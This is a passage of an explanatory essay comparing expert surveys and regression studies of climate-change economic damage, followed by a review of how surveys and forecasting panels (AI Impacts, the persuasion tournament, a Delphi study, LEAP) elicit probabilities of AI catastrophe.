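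Pindyck also asked respondents to rate their confidence in their probabilities from 1 to 5. The 230 who answered 3 or higher gave about the same most likely loss as the whole group, but usually gave lower probabilities of extreme losses. If unsure respondents give catastrophe a higher probability, part of the 26 percent may come from their difficulty with the question rather than their views about the climate. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) warns that subject experts, like most people, have little practice expressing beliefs as probabilities.

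Pindyck's estimate of the social cost of carbon was much lower when he used only the experts who were confident in their answers. He divided the benefit of avoiding any loss of 20 percent or more by the emission cuts needed to avoid it. In his worked example, a hypothetical expert's answers imply a benefit of $89 trillion and cuts of 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or $81 per tonne. The survey answers gave about $210 to $295 per tonne for all respondents, depending on the curve used, and $108 to $138 for the confident ones. The US government's figure was then about $40, but it measured the harm from one extra tonne, whereas Pindyck's is an average over a very large cut.

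Errors in small probabilities can also raise an average. If a respondent's considered view is 2 percent, a careless answer can be 20 percentage points too high but at most 2 too low. Pindyck acknowledges this problem and suspects that people with strong opinions, some of whom may have exaggerated on purpose, were more likely to reply. Some respondents may also have forgotten to include non-market harm, which would lower their estimates. He could not tell whether the errors raised or lowered the overall result.

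### What authors think of their own literature

A survey can show whether researchers knowingly depart from their field's published results. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies and surveyed the researchers who wrote those studies. They asked each researcher for two distributions, one for the published estimates and one for the "true" cost, which was to account for anything the literature had missed or got wrong.

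The surveyed experts knew roughly what the literature had found but thought it too low. According to Moore and colleagues' earlier draft, the experts' median guess for the published estimates was $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the actual median was $41. Their median estimate of the true cost was $85.

The difference almost disappears between the means, which were $151 for the published estimates and $160 for the authors' distribution for the true cost. Using means nearly closes the gap here because a few published studies report enormous costs, whereas in Howard and Sylvan's survey it widens the gap with DICE because a few respondents expect enormous losses. The authors were rejecting the low typical estimate, and they put much more probability on costs above $100 than the published estimates imply.

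Moore and colleagues then reweighted the published estimates to match the authors' views on how to build models and discount the future. The mean was $467 in the draft but $283 in the published version, so it depends heavily on details of the analysis. For comparison, the 2023 version of DICE, presented in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, has a baseline of $66.

### The 2026 survey of climate scientists

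*Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026), a report from the University of Exeter and the financial think tank Carbon Tracker, draws only on the views of climate scientists. According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, Jesse Abrams and two co-authors consulted 68 scientists from 12 countries through a survey and workshops, and the answers were anonymous. Abrams said the scientists were "unambiguous" that economic models underestimate the damage.

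They objected mostly to how economists build the models. Most losses come from local extremes such as floods and heatwaves, which hardly change the global average temperature that damage functions use. A shock in one sector can spread to others through trade, finance and migration. GDP can even rise after a disaster because rebuilding counts as output, so a model may estimate GDP correctly and still miss much of the harm.

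Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, an online research library's summary of the report, gives losses of 44 to 88 percent of GDP at 3°C, and elsewhere 43 to 88 percent at 3 to 4°C. The report calculated these figures from a combination of damage formulas informed by the 68 scientists' views, and it also proposed thresholds beyond which an economy collapses. The scientists did not give the figures as their own estimates, so we can't compare the range with Howard and Sylvan's 5 percent as if climate scientists had answered the same question.

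The economist Steve Keen and the climate scientist Tim Lenton have proposed asking climate scientists the same questions Howard and Sylvan asked, which would give a proper comparison.

### Why experts depart from the literature

Tol finds it unclear why experts depart so far from the published literature. Howard and Sylvan reply that experts can account for tipping points, social upheaval and non-market losses, which models often leave out. Their survey can't confirm this, because they didn't ask respondents to break down their total damage estimates by type of harm, and the damage question didn't mention tipping points.

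Moore and colleagues asked for such a breakdown. In the draft, 45 authors explained the difference between their estimates for the literature (averaging $60) and for the true cost (averaging $142).

| Source of the difference | Share of the $82 |
|---|---|
| Tipping points in the climate or in damages | $16 |
| Other settings of the damage function | $16 |
| Discounting | $14 |
| Non-market goods that money cannot easily replace | $13 |
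| Lasting harm to economic growth | $9 |
| Everything else, on balance | $14 |

Tipping points and non-market goods together make up $29, or about 35 percent of the difference. The true share could be higher because the damage function settings may include more non-market harm. But discounting, which is unrelated to omitted harms, accounts for a sixth of the total. Respondents also thought that better modelling of adaptation would lower the cost by $5, so they didn't only endorse changes that raised it.

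The components of DICE allow a rough check on the size of omitted harms. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reports that at 3°C the 2023 version adds 1 percentage point for tipping points to a basic loss of 1.6 percent. If the 1.6 percent covered only market losses, an assumption that overstates what is missing, Tol's sectoral shares would raise it by a factor of 1.85, to 3 percent, and tipping points would bring the total to 4 percent. The increase from 1.6 to 4 percent covers about 70 percent of the distance to Howard and Sylvan's median of 5 percent, but only a third of the distance to their mean of 8.5 percent. The allowance for tipping points is uncertain, and Howard and Sterner's much larger estimate of catastrophic harm, though statistically weak, would more than close the gap.

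The pattern across temperatures fits the tipping-point explanation less well. If experts gave higher figures mainly because they expected tipping points, the gap between their estimates and DICE's should widen as the world warms. The table compares the survey medians with a quadratic curve through the 2016 DICE model's estimate of 2.1 percent at 3°C.

| Warming | DICE (2016) | Survey median | Survey divided by DICE |
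|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 0.3% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 5°C | 5.8% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 7°C | 11.4% | 20% | 1.8 |

The gap between the experts' estimates and the model's grows in percentage points as warming increases, but the ratio between them is largest at 1.2°C, where tipping points should matter least. The ratio of the means also falls, from more than 6 to about 2. Rounding may explain some of this, since few people would write 0.3 percent rather than 1. Respondents may also hesitate to write very large percentages for the hottest scenarios. Either way, their answers seem to reflect a general belief that damage is higher more than a belief that it accelerates.

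Economists who listed climate uncertainty and tipping points among their specialities estimated larger losses. Their median was 7 percent at 3°C and 30 percent at 7°C, compared with 5 and 20 percent for all respondents. These specialists may know more about harms that models omit, or people who already expect such harms may be more likely to study them.

Experts could also be wrong about the literature's bias. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, argues that publication and citation bias may have pushed published estimates up, which would make the typical estimate too high rather than too low. Moore's respondents wrote many of these studies, so they know well what the models omit, but that gives them no special knowledge of unpublished results.

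Howard and Sylvan's results also vary with where respondents had published. At 3°C, respondents who had published in top general economics journals gave a mean estimate of 5.3 percent and a median of 4 percent. Those who had published in environmental economics journals, but not in the top general ones, gave a mean of 10.2 percent and a median of 7 percent. Both groups answered the same question, with the same instructions about non-market losses and adaptation, so the difference must come from the economists themselves or from how they read the question.

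## Why econometric estimates range from no loss to very large losses

Damage estimates from regressions of income on temperature vary far more than the estimates economists gave in Howard and Sylvan's survey. Researchers using overlapping historical records have projected everything from large gains by 2100 to the loss of more than half of the world's income. Most of this spread comes from which temperatures researchers compare and how long they assume the effect of a hot year lasts.

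### Comparing warm places with cool ones

Cross-sectional studies infer the effect of warming from income differences between warm and cool places, but those differences may have other causes. Dell, Jones and Olken (2014), in *What Do We Learn from the Weather?*, call this a long-standing obstacle to measuring the effect of climate. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, give the history of settlement and colonisation as one such cause. If colonial powers left better institutions in cool places, a regression that omits institutions will attribute their benefits to cool weather and overestimate climate damage.

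Cross-sectional estimates can also be too low. People in warm regions have already paid for air conditioning, irrigation and suitable crops. Comparing places that have finished adapting leaves out much of the cost of adapting.

In a long-difference study, researchers test whether the regions that warmed most over several decades also grew more slowly. This method controls for lasting differences between regions and covers enough time for people to adapt, but it reduces decades of data to one observation per region. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) uses data from regions within countries, and its long-difference results are so uncertain that they allow for a 22 percent gain in income per person.

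### Using yearly weather

In a panel study, the researcher usually gives each country and each year its own constant. The country constants absorb institutions, geography and anything else that stays the same, while the year constants absorb whatever affects all countries at once, such as a worldwide recession. The regression then measures whether a country does worse than usual when it is hotter than usual, compared with other countries in the same year. Since nobody chooses the weather, these hot years are close to a random experiment.

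Year-to-year comparisons measure the effects of weather, however, and Tol notes that these reveal the effect of climate only under strict conditions, roughly a perfectly working market in which people correctly foresee the future. Those conditions fail when farmers have to buy irrigation systems in large, expensive pieces and governments decide on coastal defences for everyone. Estimates that miss such slow adaptation overstate long-run damage. Yearly responses can also understate it where people can get through one dry year by pumping groundwater but could not do so for thirty years in a row.

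### Two growth equations

Researchers who study yearly weather and growth mostly use one of two equations. In the first, growth depends on the level of temperature:

g = c + y + bT

In the second, it depends on the change in temperature since the previous year:

g = c + y + b(T − T₋₁)

Here g is a country's growth rate in a given year, T is its temperature that year and T₋₁ is its temperature the year before. The constant c is for the country, the constant y is for the year, and b is the effect of one degree.

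Suppose b is −0.5 percentage points in both equations, and a country that normally grows by 2 percent a year has one year that is 1°C hotter than normal. Both equations give growth of 1.5 percent in that year. They differ only in the following year, when the temperature returns to normal. Under the first equation, growth returns to 2 percent, so the country never recovers the lost output. Under the second, the 1°C fall in temperature raises growth to 2.5 percent, and output catches up.

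Without warming, the country's output would grow from 100 to 488 over 80 years. If the country warms steadily by 3°C over that period, the growth rate under the first equation falls gradually from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and output reaches only 268. Under the second equation, each year's warming of 0.0375°C takes about 0.02 percentage points off that year's growth, and output reaches 480.

| Years | Warming | Loss if growth depends on temperature | Loss if growth depends on the change |
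|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75°C | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 1.5°C | 14% | 0.7% |
| 80 | 3°C | 45% | 1.5% |

The same coefficient gives a loss thirty times as large under the first equation as under the second. The difference keeps growing after the warming stops, because the country then grows by 0.5 percent a year indefinitely under the first equation but returns to 2 percent under the second.

### Looking for the rebound

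Researchers add earlier years' temperatures to the regression because what happens the year after a hot year should show which equation is right. Dell and colleagues did this in a 2012 study and concluded that heat lowers growth in poor countries. Newell and colleagues interpreted the same results differently, because the coefficients on earlier years' temperatures had the opposite sign to the coefficient on the current year's, as they would if output was catching up after a hot year.

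A slow recovery is harder to rule out. Marshall Burke's 2015 study is the best-known estimate based on growth effects. His newer paper, *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* (2026), tested for rebounds over up to five years. One referee found the results less noisy than those of the 2015 study but objected that economies could still recover after the fifth year. Another noted that seemingly small differences in the assumed relation between temperature and growth could make the social cost of carbon about five times as large.

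The results of several other studies fall somewhere between the two equations. Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020), in *The impact of climate conditions on economic production*, ran panel, long-difference and cross-sectional regressions on the same data, from more than 1,500 regions in 77 countries, and found no evidence of permanent effects on growth. Even so, their estimates imply a social cost of $73 to $142 per tonne of carbon dioxide for lost productivity alone. Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming*, find persistent but not permanent slowdowns. Their estimated effect is 70 percent larger when they let the response vary by country than when they assume it is the same for all countries.

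The damage estimate drawn from Kalkuhl and Wenz's paper also depends heavily on how the reader interprets it. Tol groups the paper with studies in which growth depends on the level of temperature. In his preprint, he treats it as the most pessimistic of them and reads it as implying that 3°C of warming would be enough to end economic growth.

### Burke's curve and the 800 alternatives

*Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. It related growth to the level of temperature and its square, which allowed the effect of a hot year to differ between cold and warm countries. Estimated growth peaks at 13°C, so a hot year raises growth in a country that averages 8°C and lowers it in one that averages 25°C.

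To project damage, Burke and colleagues used this curve to estimate each country's growth in each year from the temperatures that climate models forecast. The yearly differences in growth compound, and they concluded that unchecked warming would make world income 23 percent lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be.

Newell and colleagues asked how much such a result depends on the form of the equation. Economic theory does not determine whether the relationship should be linear or curved, whether temperature affects output or its growth, how many earlier years to include, or how to allow for trends unrelated to climate. The researchers combined these options into 800 plausible regressions, estimated each one on part of the data, and measured how well it predicted the rest, a procedure called cross-validation.

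Many of the regressions predicted equally well, including some that left out temperature. Among the best performers, those in which temperature affects GDP growth gave a 95 percent range for 2100 from a loss of 84 percent of GDP to a gain of 359 percent. Those in which temperature affects the level of GDP gave a range from a loss of 8.5 percent to a gain of 1.8 percent, centred on a loss of 1 to 2 percent. Burke's preferred regression was not among the best performers in any of the tests. It gives each country its own growth trend, and Newell and colleagues found that regressions with such trends fitted the past too closely and predicted badly.

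This is strong evidence against relying on the 23 percent figure, but much weaker evidence that warming does little harm. Suppose an ordinary hot year is half a degree above average and lowers growth by a quarter of a percentage point. Wars, recessions and oil prices move growth by several points, so adding temperature would barely improve a forecast for next year. But if the effect lasted, it would build up to a very large loss by 2100. Cross-validation is a poor test for such an effect because it measures how well a model forecasts yearly growth. Newell and colleagues found a clearer effect on the output of poor countries, statistically significant at the 10 percent level above 18°C, but none in rich ones.

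### The Kotz study and Uzbekistan

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They projected that world income would be 19 percent lower by mid-century than it would have been without climate change, whatever happened to emissions from then on. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of more than 100 central banks and supervisors, built the result into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk.

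Lagged effects accounted for much of the estimate. According to Pielke's critical account of the affair, *Too Big to Fail*, the bank economist Gregory Hopper traced most of the damage to temperature changes whose effect on growth lasted up to ten years without fading. In the 80-year example above, the second equation gave a loss of 1.5 percent. If each year's warming lowered growth by the same amount that year and in each of the next ten, the eventual loss would be about 15 percent. An equation in which growth depends on the change in temperature can therefore also produce a large loss if enough lagged effects add up.

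Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Burke's co-author Solomon Hsiang tested the study by Kotz and his colleagues by removing one country at a time, and found that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. Without it, Hsiang told the Washington Post, the projected loss fell from 19 to 6 percent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent in 2100, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data*. With the Uzbek data corrected, the loss was no longer statistically different from zero at any point in the century. In a separate critique, Christof Schötz argued that Kotz and his colleagues had treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence when their economies and weather move together. Allowing for this also made the results statistically insignificant.

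Kotz and his colleagues corrected the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 and changed their method. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives their new mid-century estimate as 17 percent, close to the original. Hsiang objected that scientists should not change the set-up of an experiment to get the answer they want. *Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction. The team retracted the paper in December 2025 and said it would submit a new version. In a statement that PIK (2025) sent to the website Retraction Watch, they broadly accepted the criticisms but maintained that climate change does substantial economic harm and that this harm outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy.

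The episode shows that a figure is not necessarily more objective because it comes from data. Errors in a few years of data from one small economy roughly tripled a global projection, and neither the authors nor the journal's referees caught them before publication. One referee had said that he found the results hard to believe because they were so large, and in this case his sense of what was plausible was a better guide than the regression.

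### Using the temperature of the whole planet

The largest current estimate comes from a different design, which relates GDP to the average temperature of the whole planet, oceans included. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026), Bilal and Känzig use this design and find that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world GDP by more than 20 percent.

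They argue that ordinary panel studies discard most of the effect of climate change. Suppose that in one unusually hot year every country grows by 1 percentage point less, and a country slightly hotter than the others loses a further 0.1 points. The constant for that year absorbs the 1 point that all countries lose, so the regression measures only the extra 0.1. If global heat causes damage through droughts, storms and floods that depend on the oceans and on atmospheric moisture worldwide, a panel of local temperatures will miss most of it.

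Bilal and Känzig separate yearly swings in global temperature from the long-run trend, then track GDP over the following ten years. The swings come from volcanic eruptions, solar cycles and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In data on 173 countries since 1960, the loss in GDP per person from a swing scaled up to 1°C peaks at 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent range of 6 to 22 percent. In data on 43 countries since 1860, the loss peaks at 18 percent.

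These figures describe a temporary shock, after which the temperature stays only about half a degree above its trend. To estimate the effect of a permanent one-degree rise, Bilal and Känzig divide the accumulated loss of GDP by the accumulated extra warmth. For example, if GDP stayed 11 percent lower while the temperature stayed half a degree higher, a permanent one-degree rise would lower GDP by 22 percent. Their two datasets give losses of 22 and 34 percent.

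Bilal and Känzig's November 2024 draft put the loss from 1°C of warming at 12 percent. The latest version gives a larger loss, but its social cost of carbon is lower, at a little over $1,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide compared with $1,367 in the draft. Most of the increase in the estimated loss therefore probably comes from restating it for a permanent 1°C rise rather than from new evidence of harm.

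If warming reaches 3°C by 2100, about 2°C more than in 2024, they project that GDP will be 53 percent lower than it would be without the further warming, with a range of 29 to 77 percent. They assume that temperature affects only the level of output, so a very large estimate doesn't require a growth effect. When they apply the same method to local temperatures, they estimate that a permanent 1°C rise lowers GDP by about 3 percent, and the result is not statistically significant.

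The design's weakness is that there is only one global temperature each year, so the data since 1960 contain just sixty temperature values, however many countries are included. Anything else that affected the world economy in the same years can distort the result. Bilal and Känzig control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and find that their estimate does not depend on any single year. They also estimate that world GDP per person would now be more than 20 percent higher if the planet had not warmed after 1960.

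### The dispute in 2026

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that historical data cannot reliably show the size of climate damage with any research design. The effect of heat differs between countries and changes as they grow richer, and there are too few observations to estimate all these differences. Curtin notes in a summary that El Salvador and Iraq have the same average temperature, although El Salvador has a tropical service economy and Iraq is a desert oil state. A regression like Burke's places them at the same point on one curve.

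A few disasters can shape the estimated curve for every country. When Curtin and Burgess removed six of the more than 6,000 observations in Burke's data, the estimated effect shrank by about a quarter. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year, and Armenia's economic collapse after the fall of the Soviet Union happened in a cold one. Neither had much to do with the weather, but both affect what the regression implies for the United States. Pielke writes in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that the effect also disappears when the sample is limited to the years after 2000.

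Curtin and Burgess object that Bilal and Känzig's estimate may partly reflect El Niño, which warms the planet but also shifts rainfall and brings drought to parts of the tropics. If those droughts reduce GDP, the regression will attribute the loss to global temperature, even though the same amount of warming from greenhouse gases might not bring the same droughts. They report that the results from data since 1960, which Bilal and Känzig use for their main projections, are sensitive to El Niño. The results from data since 1860 are more robust but leave out many of the countries most exposed to climate change.

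Bilal and Känzig answer part of this in their paper. They report similar estimates after excluding El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and they find that hot years for the planet bring more extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which together account for about half of the loss. The two teams therefore disagree about how much of the effect since 1960 remains without El Niño, which others can check. It is harder to determine whether natural swings in temperature do the same harm as lasting warming, because the historical record contains so little lasting warming for comparison.

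Others defend the older methods. In *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, Owen and Schneider (2026) accept that local studies may miss shocks common to all countries, but object that a single global temperature hides where and how the damage occurs. They work at the EDHEC Climate Institute, a French business school's research centre that makes its own regional projections. After the Kotz retraction, the institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argued that these projections use different data and still agree with Kotz's in sign and order of magnitude. That answers the complaint about Uzbekistan, but agreement between regressions of the same kind does little to rule out problems they share.

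Pielke suggests that the flaws behind the Kotz retraction affect the whole literature. Curtin and Burgess do not go that far, and they neither call for retractions nor claim that climate change is harmless. Jabusch, an investor whose description of their paper they reviewed, stresses that their conclusion is about measurement. If Curtin and Burgess are right, estimates of small losses are as unreliable as estimates of large ones.

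### Whether regressions give lower figures than surveys

The claim that data give more optimistic estimates than experts holds for some of these designs and fails badly for others.

| Design | Study | Loss of world GDP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local weather affects the level of output | Newell and colleagues | 1–2% |
| Local weather affects growth | Burke and colleagues | 23% |
| Global temperature affects the level of output | Bilal and Känzig | 53% |

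The averages in Howard and Sylvan's survey range from a median of 5 percent at 3°C to a mean of 16.1 percent at 5°C. They are well above the estimates in the first row of the table and well below those in the other two. Even the lower end of Bilal and Känzig's range, 29 percent at 3°C, is more than three times the survey mean of 8.5 percent at the same warming.

The regressions that find modest losses don't always give lower estimates than the survey either. Bilal and Känzig summarise earlier work on local temperature as implying a loss of 1 to 3 percent for each degree of permanent warming. If losses rise in proportion to warming, the loss at 3°C is 3 to 9 percent, a range that includes the survey's median and mean.

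The data have not settled which regression to believe, so the choice is still a matter of judgement. An economist can have good reasons to prefer the small estimates. Evidence of a rebound after hot years counts against permanent growth effects, and sixty annual temperatures are weak evidence for a loss of half the world's income.

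## How AI catastrophe probabilities are elicited

Readers who doubt a probability of AI catastrophe can only examine the procedure that produced it, whereas economists can rerun a regression with other data or assumptions. Published probabilities range from less than 0.5 percent to more than 20 percent, partly because they describe different events.

### Questionnaires that people answer once

The simplest procedure is to send experts a questionnaire and summarise the replies. In an early example, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the early surveys, respondents from the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, and technical researchers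 at around 7 percent. In a later survey of people who work on AI safety and governance, the median answer was about 10 percent, and individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

AI Impacts, a research group, sent out nearly the same questionnaire in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the group invited people who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research. The invitations reached about 18,500 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15 percent) took part. The invitation offered $50 for taking part and gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. Respondents did not see anyone else's answers or revise their own later.

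Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among several kinds of long-run impact, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was the question about extinction or disempowerment, which had three randomly assigned versions. About half saw the general version without a time limit, a quarter the hundred-year version, and a quarter the version about losing control.

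The general version of the question had a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the hundred-year version had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The version about losing control had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent. Losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so a group with consistent views could not rate it as more likely than extinction from AI by any route. People were randomly assigned to the versions, so the wording is a more likely explanation for the inconsistency than differences between the groups.

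Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questionnaire named no mechanism for extinction and left the AI's abilities and their timing unclear. The hundred-year version of the question does set a date for the outcome, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence is fairly demanding, but his objection about mechanism is harder to answer. A question that names no mechanism covers all of them, as an estimate of total risk should, but readers can't tell from an answer of 5 percent whether the respondent was thinking of engineered viruses, a war or a slow loss of influence.

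Few people left the AI Impacts survey once they had started. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question about extinction had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5 percent. The 85 percent who never replied are a larger concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the response rate is normal for such a large mailing. O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a 2025 survey, had a response rate of only 4 percent.

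No such calculation covers people who ignored the invitation. If all of them would have answered 1 percent, the true median would be 1 percent. The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so the headline figure can't be the result of people taking part because they were already concerned about AI. Researchers who find the subject silly may still have stayed away, though AI Impacts thinks few people refused because of their opinions.

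The 2023 answers are now more than three years old. In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon".

Some newer surveys don't ask for a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on one in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk, since even a researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction might well want to slow down.

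In March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked for a probability in the Harvard survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed an audience that had come to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. The audience's median before the talk was already about ten times that of the AI researchers.

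### Forecasters who discuss and revise

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved far fewer people and took far more of their time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty were experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the others mostly in biological, nuclear or climate risks, or long-run risks in general. The rest were superforecasters. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

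Forecasting contests usually reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. For its long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. It also gave prizes for good written reasons. Reciprocal scoring gives people a motive to think hard about a distant event, but it measures knowledge of other people's opinions. If the whole group is wrong about AI, a forecaster who shares the error will score well.

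The two groups still disagreed widely after months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within about five years, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent. For human extinction caused by AI by the same date, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers should have concentrated the discussion on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability, instead of spreading it over 59 questions. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

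A Delphi study also lets experts revise their answers, but it keeps them anonymous. Each expert answers, reads what the others answered and why, and answers again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 experts in three such rounds in late 2025. The experts judged severity only for the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risk, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

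Without new measures, the expert panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5 percent. This category covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm. The mean was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, the mean for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent, and none of the 24 risks had a mean below 5 percent.

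These numbers are high partly because the definition of "catastrophic" is broad. It includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The first two thresholds are hardly equivalent, since equating them values each death at only $100,000. Ordinary crime could also reach the financial threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI figures of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would pass $100 billion in the United States alone. Only some of that crime involves AI, but an expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to keep growing could predict a catastrophe without expecting any deaths. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not match and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

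Readers also cannot add up the figures for separate risks to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If eighteen risks each had a 10 percent probability, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent if they were independent and 10 percent if they were all descriptions of the same event. The actual chance would lie between those figures because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them. The researchers did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

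### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys every month. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel, known as LEAP, has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters either ranked in the top 2 percent of an earlier forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or earned a certificate from Good Judgment Inc, which hosts such tournaments. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and weights their answers to match the US population.

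Not every LEAP panelist answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Because fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, LEAP's "median expert" represents a different group from the median author in an AI Impacts survey.

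A standing panel makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds. When AI Impacts gets different answers in two rounds, some of the difference may come from a change in respondents. LEAP can ask the same people the same question twice, and first did so in its eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

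In one early LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected, and the institute corrected its report. The objection was sound because experts with very different expectations can give the same answer. An expert who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will see rapid progress would answer 23 percent, and so would one who gives a 23 percent chance that everyone will see it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will.

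LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. For an AI catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' medians separately for slow and rapid AI progress. It also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this smaller event a 70 percent chance and the median expert 62 percent, although the superforecasters had been far less worried than the AI experts in 2022.

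### The results side by side

The table gives the main results. "Disempowerment" is short for permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

| Survey | Event caused by AI | Date | Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment | No limit | 149 AI researchers | 5% | 15.7% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | No limit | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
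| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | No limit | 661 AI researchers | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | Within 100 years | 655 AI researchers | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | No limit | 2,704 AI researchers | 5% | 9.0% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | AI experts | 12% | – |
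| Tournament, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.1% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | AI experts | 3% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | – |
| Delphi study, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Experts | – | 21.5% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, with AI companies largely unimpeded | No limit | 89 people, before the talk | 40–60% | 50.5% |
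| LEAP, 2026 | Catastrophe, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | Experts | 2% | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | Catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | Experts | 10% | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts | 62% | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Superforecasters | 70% | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | General public | 35% | – |

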